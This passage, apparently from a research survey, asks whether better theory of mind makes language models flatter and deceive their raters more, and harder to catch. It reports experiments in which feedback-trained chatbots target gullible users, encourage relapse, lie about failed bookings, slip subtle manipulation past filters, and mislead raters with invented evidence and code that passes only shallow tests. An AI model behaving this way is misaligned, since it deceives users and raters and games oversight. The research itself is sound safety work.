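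A newer model doesn't always score higher. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9%, slightly below the 71.6% of a GPT-3.5 version from 2023. Luna is a lighter model, and it had to reply with just an option label, which may have lowered its score. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences between models on these benchmarks.

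### Beliefs about beliefs

Higher-order questions can be much easier than they look. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is nominally fourth-order, but if all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many different events a reader needs to settle each layer of the question. By that count, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an established benchmark, were truly fourth-order.

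You et al. built a new benchmark, HOPTOM, in which every layer depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly when asked directly.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
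| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot, participants who could not reread the stories got 33.3% right overall and 6.7% at fourth order. The second-order scores are more relevant here, and they suggest that models make many mistakes about what one person thinks another person thinks. The fourth- and fifth-order scores matter little, because flattering a writer doesn't require reasoning about beliefs nested that deeply.

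Many of these mistakes seem to be failures to keep track of who knows what. You et al. had a model convert each story once into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, then had an ordinary program look up the answers. GPT-6 Sol scored 42% on fourth-order questions about written stories when it reasoned step by step, and 76% with this method.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to find out what three benchmarks measure. A model turned each story into a starting state and a series of simple actions, such as moving, opening or telling. A program then carried out the actions that were possible and recorded the state of the world after each. The model answered the question from that record. This raised GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 88.3% on a benchmark about household activities, where people scored 82.5%. On a benchmark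 with several interacting characters, its score rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, and people scored 93.5%.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they lose track of events. But the program also recorded which character had seen or heard what, and tracking that is arguably part of theory of mind. Yi's team inspected 40 of the remaining errors and found that in 27 the record was correct but the model failed to reason about beliefs or alternatives. A low benchmark score may therefore greatly understate how well a model would read a rater, because a conversation with a rater requires little of this tracking, but models still make errors of social judgment when the tracking is done for them.

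### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behavior, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind. For example, a model might be able to say, if asked, that a writer is insecure, but still give that writer the same comments as everyone else.

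The simplest example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92.1% of the time, yet it earned 0.86 points per round less than perfect play. If it had always played the move that beat its own prediction, it would have earned only 0.12 points per round less than perfect play.

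Those models are old, but some newer studies find similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63.2%, so it had much of the relevant information but wasn't using it.

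Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, put models in a simulated house where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45.0% on questions about what their partners knew, but none of them completed any task in all three attempts. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares an average score with a requirement to succeed every time. On single attempts at the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% and answered 44.2% of the belief questions correctly. That gap is still large, but the hard tasks were generated mostly from examples that models had failed. Models don't always know more than they can use, since on the standard tasks GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures and Gemini-Pro did better at completing tasks (39.2%) than at answering the questions (27.5%).

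A coordination game gives a cleaner test of whether models separate their own knowledge from somebody else's. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players with different professions see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a sailor, and the words are "recipe," "anchor," "galley" and "house." The best choice depends on who knows what:

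- If both know each other's profession, they should pick "galley," which relates to both.
- If only the chef knows the other player's profession, they should pick "anchor." The sailor has no reason to think of kitchens, and the chef should realize this.
- If neither knows, they should pick "house," because a word tied to either profession would mean nothing special to the other player.

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two kinds. Most of the others did so in only 20–30% of games where one player knew more, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it also generated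 the word lists, and most of the other models were small.

The third situation resembles writing for an anonymous annotator. A model that performs poorly in this situation would be less able to tailor its flattery to the annotator, because it would wrongly assume that the annotator shares its own associations.

A model can also please a rater by controlling what the rater sees, as the software-installing assistant did by hiding error messages. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plan this kind of control. They gave a model the goal of making Sally believe something, rather than asking it where Sally thinks the marble is, and let it move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. Some goals involved true beliefs and others false ones, and some involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

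Slater's team tested six models on 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its success depended more on the story's setting. Both models and people found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of the odds with true ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, but it is a fairly weak one. False beliefs are probably harder to create because they require hiding things as well as showing them, and models may get better at that. GPT-5 was already about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them. However, the characters obeyed every instruction and never grew suspicious, which makes them much easier to manage than real raters.

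### Predicting one particular rater

To predict a particular rater, a model may have to learn that person's habits from experience. In rock, paper, scissors, the model had to learn only one habit of its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a harder test, a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents are programs, and several of them predict the model's next move, so the researchers can compare the model's guesses about those predictions with the actual predictions.

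GPT-5.4 used knowledge of an opponent's beliefs well but was poor at inferring them. When Xie and colleagues told it the opponent's current belief, it chose the best move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without that information. In a separate test, it had to infer the belief from the record of past rounds, and its estimates had about twice the squared error of a constant guess. Human raters may be easier to learn than these opponents, which keep adapting to the model's play, because a rater's preferences, such as a liking for bullet points, probably change little from day to day.

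Training can improve such predictions, and Xie's team showed that it helps to know who the opponent is. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents' moves from a prompt that described the type of opponent and its settings. Training reduced the squared error from 0.081 to 0.010. On a new set of games, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training on examples that all included the description, the error without it was 0.049, compared with 0.034 after the same amount of training on examples of which half omitted it. These results are some evidence for the prediction link of the chain, and they suggest that targeting will be easier when something in the conversation identifies the rater.

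Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the same small model on examples of good moves. It then won more often against the opponent used in training, but its reports of that opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than giving the same answer every time. So training can make a model better at playing against an opponent without teaching it to report what the opponent believes. If rater-pleasing works the same way, a low theory-of-mind score would be weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to please its raters.

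*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several methods of predicting how a particular annotator will rate an item. One of them, matrix factorization, uses only records of who gave which rating to which item. If two annotators have mostly agreed in the past, it predicts that they will agree again. It doesn't need the text or any information about what an annotator believes, but it does need past ratings linked to individual raters, which a model won't have in an ordinary conversation unless someone supplies them.

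Predictions about raters may also be least accurate where tailoring answers to them would help a model most. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict from a text alone how much annotators would disagree about whether it was offensive. Their predictions correlated moderately with the actual disagreement. Texts that split annotators into opposing groups were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated the split. A model that tailors its answers to raters gains nothing where they all agree, so it needs to recognize the cases that divide them.

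A user who has written at length gives a model much more information. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 reads a sports fan's free-text comments and infers how the fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10. This is easier than predicting how someone will judge an answer they haven't seen, because the comments already contain an opinion. Users also reveal traits they never state. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models wrongly agreed more than twice as often when a message signaled little openness to disagreement. The models evidently responded to something about the user, although they may have reacted to the wording without inferring anything about the person who wrote it.

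### Honesty, tact and flattery

Even a perfect understanding of the listener doesn't determine what a model will say. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice with a mathematical model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. In a typical story, somebody has baked a cake and asks how it tastes. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars and must choose one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing."

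The mathematical model gives each remark a total value with three parts:

total value = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × presentation

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the speaker's true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener infers. Presentation measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights ω represent how much the speaker cares about each part. The speaker is more likely to choose higher-value remarks, so researchers can estimate the weights from the speaker's choices.

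An example with invented numbers shows how honesty can turn into flattery as one weight grows. Suppose a cake deserves one star, the weight on informativeness is 1, and the weight on presentation is 0.

| Remark | Chance the listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Value if ω_soc = 1 | Value if ω_soc = 1.2 | Value if ω_soc = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.98** | 1.22 | 1.58 |
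| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.1 | 0.90 | **1.32** | 1.95 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | 0.19 | 1.15 | **2.59** |

The speaker understands the listener equally well in all three cases, and only the weight the speaker gives to kindness differs. As that weight increases, the best remark changes from blunt to tactful to false.

Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with different amounts of reasoning. They also estimated the balance each model projected, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). With no special instructions, a small amount of reasoning moved this balance about 0.23 toward informative. But when a prompt told the models to make the listener feel good, they shifted toward looking kind and away from being informative, a pattern the team had predicted for sycophancy. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning.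 People given similar goals shifted much less.

Extra reasoning made these models more honest by default and more flattering when flattery was the goal. If better theory of mind works the same way, its effect on rater-pleasing will depend heavily on what feedback training rewards. Murthy and colleagues also found some sign of this when they trained two open models on two sets of preference data. Human preferences that emphasized helpfulness and harmlessness led to more weight on kindness than synthetic preferences that emphasized truthfulness and following instructions. The choice of starting model seemed to matter even more. All the models chose from a fixed list of remarks about other people's cakes and poems, so these weights may not carry over to long conversations.

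### Do models with better theory of mind flatter more?

No published study seems to have measured both theory of mind and sycophancy in many models to see whether the two are correlated. Two related studies are suggestive at most, and neither measured whether the models understood anybody's beliefs. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages in which they answered questions more accurately, but each correlation rests on just six languages. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models played characters of varying agreeableness, and nine of 13 models became more sycophantic when the character was more agreeable.

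A correlation between theory of mind and sycophancy across existing models would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to have better theory of mind, but their developers have also worked harder to remove sycophancy, so the correlation could be negative even if theory of mind makes flattery easier to learn. A better experiment would train only one of two copies of a model to predict raters more accurately, give both copies the same feedback training, and then compare how much each flatters and whom.

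## Studies of people: theory of mind, lying and flattery

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) taught some three-year-olds about beliefs and others about something else, then gave all of them the same chance to gain something by lying.

### Teaching children about beliefs

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes an experiment in which each child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where the candy was and always chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win only by pointing to the empty one. Ding's team kept the 42 children who pointed to the cup with the candy in all ten rounds and randomly assigned them to six sessions of training in either theory of mind or quantitative reasoning.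 In one theory-of-mind exercise, children discovered that a pencil box held something other than pencils, then had to say what somebody who hadn't looked inside would expect.

After the training, the children who had learned about beliefs began to lie consistently, and the others lied significantly less. The difference lasted more than a month. Both groups could win the same candy, so the difference probably came from what the first group had learned about minds. This is good evidence for the reward link, at least in people, because the same incentive produced more deception once the children understood their opponent.

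Winning this game doesn't prove that a child is thinking about beliefs, because the child could just learn that pointing to the empty cup produces candy. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a similar deception task, but only two of those six could correctly predict where their opponent would look. A model could likewise learn to praise apologetic writers without thinking about what they believe.

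The closest human parallel to feedback training is a study in which children learned to deceive without being taught. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children just under three played a similar game for treats, ten rounds a day for ten days. Few could deceive at first, but most discovered how and were doing it systematically by the last day. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life* reports that the fastest learners had scored higher on theory of mind and on executive function, which includes self-control. The slowest group still lied only 41% of the time at the end.

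About a hundred rewarded rounds were enough to teach most of these children to deceive, and theory of mind may mainly have affected how quickly they learned. Feedback training involves far more rounds, so a model's weak theory of mind may not protect raters for long.

### Older children and polite lies

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, ran a similar training experiment on a kind of lie closer to flattery. A researcher gave each child a present the child had already ranked as undesirable, such as a garbage bag, said she had chosen it herself, and asked how the child liked it. The team kept 66 children aged nine and ten who had answered honestly. About half then spent four weekly sessions discussing what story characters thought and felt, while the rest discussed stories about physical events.

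Two weeks later, the researchers repeated the test with a different bad present. They gave each child 1 point for claiming to like it and another for giving a plausible reason. The table shows the average scores.

| Measure | Group | Before training | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (0–8) | Trained | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind (0–8) | Control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
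| Polite lying (0–2) | Trained | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Polite lying (0–2) | Control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Lying rose and fell along with theory of mind, which is consistent with one causing the other, but there are other possible explanations. In one of the training stories, a girl who wants a turn on a swing falsely tells the friend using it that the friend's mother said to go home, and the teacher asked the class what a character could say to change somebody's mind. So the trained children may have picked up deception as a tactic. Each group also had its own teacher and met as a single class, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the teacher. And differences in how much the children's theory of mind improved accounted for only 6.4% of the variation in lying two weeks after the training.

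### How strong the link is outside training

Among children given no special training, those with better theory of mind lie only slightly more. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, cite two meta-analyses that found average correlations of 0.17 and 0.23 between theory of mind and lying, so theory of mind accounts for about 3–5% of the variation in lying.

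Wang's team also followed 104 preschoolers for eight months, testing them three times on false beliefs and on a version of the hiding game. Scores on the two tests were not significantly correlated when taken at the same time. But children who scored one standard deviation above average on false beliefs told about a quarter of a standard deviation more lies four months later, after adjusting for earlier lying, verbal ability and other factors. Earlier lying didn't predict later understanding of false beliefs.

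Other studies disagree about which abilities matter. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 slightly younger children over a similar period. Understanding that people want different things predicted lying, as did understanding who has access to knowledge, but false-belief understanding did not. Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2019), whose study Wang and colleagues review, tested children at four and again at six and found no link between theory of mind and lying.

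If understanding desires matters more than understanding false beliefs, the Sally test is a poor predictor of who will learn to deceive. Language models did well on the CogToM tests' questions about desires, so they may already have the ability more useful for deception. But the evidence from children is too inconsistent to show which component of theory of mind a developer should worry about.

### Keeping a lie consistent

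Follow-up questions expose many lies. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee studied this by leaving a child alone with a hidden toy that the child wasn't supposed to look at. An adult then asked whether the child had peeked, what the toy was and how the child knew. A child who denies peeking but then mentions the toy's color reveals the lie.

Talwar and Lee found that children who understood first-order false beliefs were more likely to deny having peeked. Children who understood second-order beliefs were better at keeping their later answers consistent with the denial. This makes sense, because a child has to track what the adult thinks the child knows to keep up the lie.

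Later findings are largely similar. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* found that primary-school children who better understood the role of planning in how people interpret things were also better at keeping their denials consistent. Gao and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Williams and others that used the disappointing-gift task. In that study, second-order understanding was associated with maintaining a polite lie better but did not significantly predict telling one. One or both of the meta-analyses that Wang and colleagues cite also found that theory of mind correlated much more strongly with maintaining lies than with telling them.

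How well a child understands the listener seems to have a small effect on whether the child lies, and a larger one on whether the child can keep up the lie when questioned. This is the best evidence from children that better theory of mind makes deception harder to detect. By analogy, if a suspicious writer asked an assistant what exactly was good about an essay it had praised, a model with better theory of mind could give an answer that the writer would accept.

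But a child can tell a consistent story without deceiving an adult. Gao's team, for example, had coders judge whether a child's explanation was plausible, which doesn't measure how often the person who gave the present would have believed it. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* summarizes research showing that people are generally poor at detecting deception and tend to assume that others are telling the truth. If a rater would have believed even a clumsy lie, better theory of mind can't reduce detection much further. It would make more difference with auditors who ask questions.

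### Flattery depends on who is listening

Children also learn to adjust their praise to their audience. University of Toronto Magazine describes a study in which Genyue Fu and Kang Lee asked children aged three to six to rate drawings by people they knew and by strangers, both when the artist was in the room and when the artist was away. Three-year-olds gave the same ratings either way, but five- and six-year-olds gave higher ratings when the artist was present. Boing Boing's *Kids learn to flatter around 4* (2008) adds that half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist, and that children inflated their ratings more for people they knew than for strangers.

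Fu and Lee effectively ran a contrast test by keeping the drawing the same and changing only the audience. Someone who heard only the ratings given in front of the artist might have concluded that these children were generous raters.

The change comes at around the age when children begin to pass the Sally test, which suggests a link with theory of mind, but children of that age are also gaining self-control and learning manners. More direct evidence that children target their lies comes from a doctoral dissertation by Klafka, who found that by age four, children adapt their lies to what the listener knows. From about five, they also lie to protect their reputation with other children.

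### Flattery at work

All adults understand false beliefs, so studies of adults have to measure finer differences in ability. Workplace researchers often use "political skill," which Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) define as the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to influence them. Political skill also includes seeming sincere and building a network, so it is broader than theory of mind. Ingratiation is behavior intended to make someone like you, such as compliments, favors and agreement.

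Treadway, Ferris and colleagues (2007), in *The moderating role of subordinate political skill on supervisors' impressions*, studied whether supervisors notice when their subordinates ingratiate themselves. Supervisors noticed it less in politically skilled subordinates. When they did notice it, they rated the subordinate as less cooperative and helpful. According to Business Psychology's summary of the study, Treadway considers appearing sincere the most important ingredient of successful ingratiation.

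*Ingratiation in the Workplace*, a later survey of 228 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in Chinese firms, also found that supervisors were less likely to perceive ingratiation by politically skilled subordinates, but that supervisors who were politically skilled themselves were likely to perceive it. This is about as close as research on people gets to testing whether insight makes rater-pleasing harder to detect. It seems that insight does make it harder, unless the evaluator is skilled too.

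Political skill also affects how well ingratiation works. Harris, Zivnuska and colleagues (2007), in *The impact of political skill on impression management effectiveness*, surveyed 173 pairs of employees and supervisors in a state agency about ingratiation and four other tactics, including self-promotion and intimidation. Among employees who used any of the tactics heavily, the politically skilled got better ratings from their supervisors, but among those who used them little, the unskilled did. *Influence and promotability* found a similar pattern in women: those who ingratiated more tended to be better liked if they were politically skilled, and supervisors rated the people they liked as more promotable.

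All of these studies are surveys, so none can show that skill caused the results. Politically skilled people may be more pleasant to work with, and a supervisor who sees their compliments as friendly may be judging them correctly rather than failing to detect flattery.

### Obvious flattery

Flattery can work even when it comes from a computer. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites a meta-analysis finding that flattery improves people's opinion of the flatterer, possibly because people like to think well of themselves. It also describes experiments by Reeves and Nass in which people liked a computer more if it flattered them than if it criticized them or gave no feedback. In another experiment, flattery improved people's ratings of the computer's performance, which is the kind of judgment that feedback training relies on. In a third, people responded to a computer's flattery as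 they would to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers.

Whether obvious flattery backfires seems to depend on who is judging it. In Treadway's study, supervisors marked down subordinates whose ingratiation they noticed. Onlookers can also hold flattery against the person being flattered. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) argue in *Too Naïve to Lead* that leaders who visibly reward flatterers risk looking naive. A third party reading a transcript has no ego at stake, so they may notice flattery more easily than the user who received it. However, the onlookers in that research could see who was being rewarded, while someone auditing a model may see only one conversation.

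### What carries over to trained models

The result most likely to carry over to AI models is that understanding a target changes which tactics work. In the hiding game and the office studies, people who understood their target got better results from the same tactic, or were at least more likely to use it. This requires no human feelings, only a process that repeats what was rewarded, such as feedback training.

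The effect in Ding's experiment is probably larger than what we should expect in AI models. Those three-year-olds went from never lying to lying consistently because they gained a basic ability they had lacked. Current models can already say false things that suit the listener, so better theory of mind may change their behavior much less. The studies of adults are a better comparison, since nearly all adults can flatter and they differ mainly in how well they do it.

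People also have reasons for restraint that training doesn't supply automatically. An employee caught flattering the boss may have to live with the result for years. Some people tell the truth whatever the consequences, as *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes. A model usually gets its score at the end of an episode, and if the rater was fooled, the score doesn't discourage the tactic. Developers can train a model to value honesty, but high scores for approval-seeking will work against that training.

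*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* treats flattery as a product of people's concern for their reputation and their wish for company. A model can learn to flatter without either motive, but without them it might be less likely than a person to flatter someone whose approval has never affected its scores.

People and models differ most in how their flattery can be detected. A supervisor can't rerun a meeting to find out whether a subordinate would have given a different boss the same opinion. Fu and Lee could ask each child about the drawings again, but the child might remember the earlier rating. A developer can run a contrast test on copies of the same model thousands of times, and no copy will remember the earlier runs. Supervisors' failure to notice skilled flattery is therefore a reasonable guide to what raters will miss, but not to what developers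 could find if they ran the test.

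## Training experiments with human and simulated raters

Developers can collect thumbs-up ratings for free, and each rating comes from the person the model has just been talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on such ratings to see what the chatbots would learn if some users rewarded bad behavior. Other language models played the users, but the experiment is still good evidence that feedback training can produce targeted approval-seeking.

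### Learning from simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it in four settings:

- In therapy talk, users describe a problem such as gambling, smoking or theft. They want to give in to it, and they rate the chatbot highly if it encourages them.
- In booking assistance, users ask for a flight, a hotel room or a table. The booking tool returns an error that they can't see, and they tend to give a low rating if the chatbot mentions it.
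- In action advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who try it enjoy it, which tends to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation.
- In political questions, a user's question reveals a political leaning, and the user rewards agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to make the model more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write ones like those in the second. This method suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. The updated model held new conversations,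 and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

In the first runs, every user rewarded the bad behavior. Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, with some exceptions in action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as if no error had occurred. The training method reinforced whichever replies scored well and had no special way to search for manipulation.

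These runs show that a model's earlier safety training may offer little protection when ratings favor behavior that conflicts with it. They don't measure how often real ratings reward bad behavior, because the researchers chose settings in which it would score well.

### Two users in a hundred

Because not all therapy users want encouragement to gamble, Williams and colleagues split them into a susceptible group, who rewarded such encouragement, and a second group, who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes on susceptible users described traits that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes on the others suggested they could make their own decisions.

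Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users shrank. The arithmetic of targeting predicts this result when a model can identify susceptible raters accurately.

But a model hardly needs theory of mind to identify a gullible user when it can read "gullible" in the notes on that user. The researchers had a similar worry, so they tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of susceptible and other users.

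| What set susceptible users apart | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in the opening message, with no notes | The model learned to target them faster than it had with the notes |
| Faint hints in the opening message, with no notes | The model struggled when it had one turn, but not when it had two |
| Nothing in the opening message, only their later replies | The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
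| Notes suggesting that they liked red, while others liked blue | The model learned to target them faster than it had with notes on gullibility |

A preference for red is unrelated to how someone will respond to encouragement, so the model evidently learned only that certain details went with high ratings. Targeting therefore doesn't require theory of mind if a reliable marker identifies the users to target. Williams and colleagues suggest that the notes about gullibility may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

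Theory of mind should matter more when the model has to infer susceptibility from the conversation. The 75% and 20% figures show that the model often got this wrong, though it was accurate enough when half of the users were susceptible. With a 2% share, however, a model in the earlier worked example had to flatter susceptible raters more than 12 times as often as others before targeting was worthwhile, and this model's ratio was less than 4. A model that read people better might exceed that threshold. The runs with subtle cues all used an even split, and the 2% run used explicit notes, so the experiment did not test the most relevant case, in which the model can recognize a small susceptible minority only from subtle cues.

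### What the tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues. One measures whether a hint from the user changes the model's answers to quiz questions, and the other measures whether the user's attitude to a piece of work changes the model's feedback. They also ran a benchmark for toxic language. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training had been susceptible. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no differences from the original model.

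This supports the step of the argument about detection, though the benchmarks were a poor match for the behavior. There is no reason to expect a model that has learned to encourage gullible patients to do so in a quiz. When GPT-4o-mini judged conversations like those used in training, it could recognize the overt encouragement in therapy talk and the agreement with extreme political views. It was less reliable on action advice and bookings, where the manipulation was subtler.

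A contrast test worked better. The researchers showed a model trained with 10% susceptible users two versions of the same restaurant owner, who was three days into quitting methamphetamine. The notes described him in one version as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, and in the other as willing to examine how his addiction had affected his family. The model encouraged a relapse in the first case and argued against it in the second. The researchers knew which trait to change, but an outside tester would not.

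They also asked this model to write out its reasoning and keep questioning its own motives before it replied. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, though it quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. The model had not written such reasoning during training, so the text may have been an after-the-fact justification. A reviewer who looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed many of these cases.

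### How safety measures made the behavior subtler

Williams and colleagues mixed publicly available examples of safe behavior into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy talk. It improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the added data had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini could see the hidden error and had been told that concealing an error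 was deception, yet it often failed to remove these conversations. The filter removed the obvious manipulation but left subtle manipulation among the highly rated examples, and training then reinforced it.

Such a result can occur even if the model doesn't know that a judge exists. If a filter removes 95% of crude lies and 30% of gentle nudges, a model trained on the remaining examples will tend to nudge. Subtler behavior is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind than it may seem.

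Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't always fail, and people who try something harmful aren't always happier for it. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users resembled the simulated ones. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that it can happen, but the experiment can't show how often it would. They add that with paid annotators, a model can usually learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

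### Paid raters with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model could learn such general tactics well enough to fool real people. In the question-answering task, the model saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program that passed every software test, with an average of 34 tests per program.

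The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that human raters usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

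Then 35 experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The raters were paid more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Flattery would therefore have helped the model little, since its outputs had to look correct.

Training raised the raters' approval but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often raters misjudged an output before and after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

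| Training setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters spent about as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, but afterward it stuck to its answer and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Several of these programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater had written but failed most of the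 real ones.

A model that learned to satisfy simple tests during training would do well on other simple tests without representing a rater, so those programs don't necessarily come from a model that predicts what its raters will check.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a better reward, given only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed reward. On the reading questions, the model's explanations remained unconvincing and often left raters unsure. The flawed reward, rather than training itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in how persuasive wrong outputs were.

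### A dispute over the reading questions

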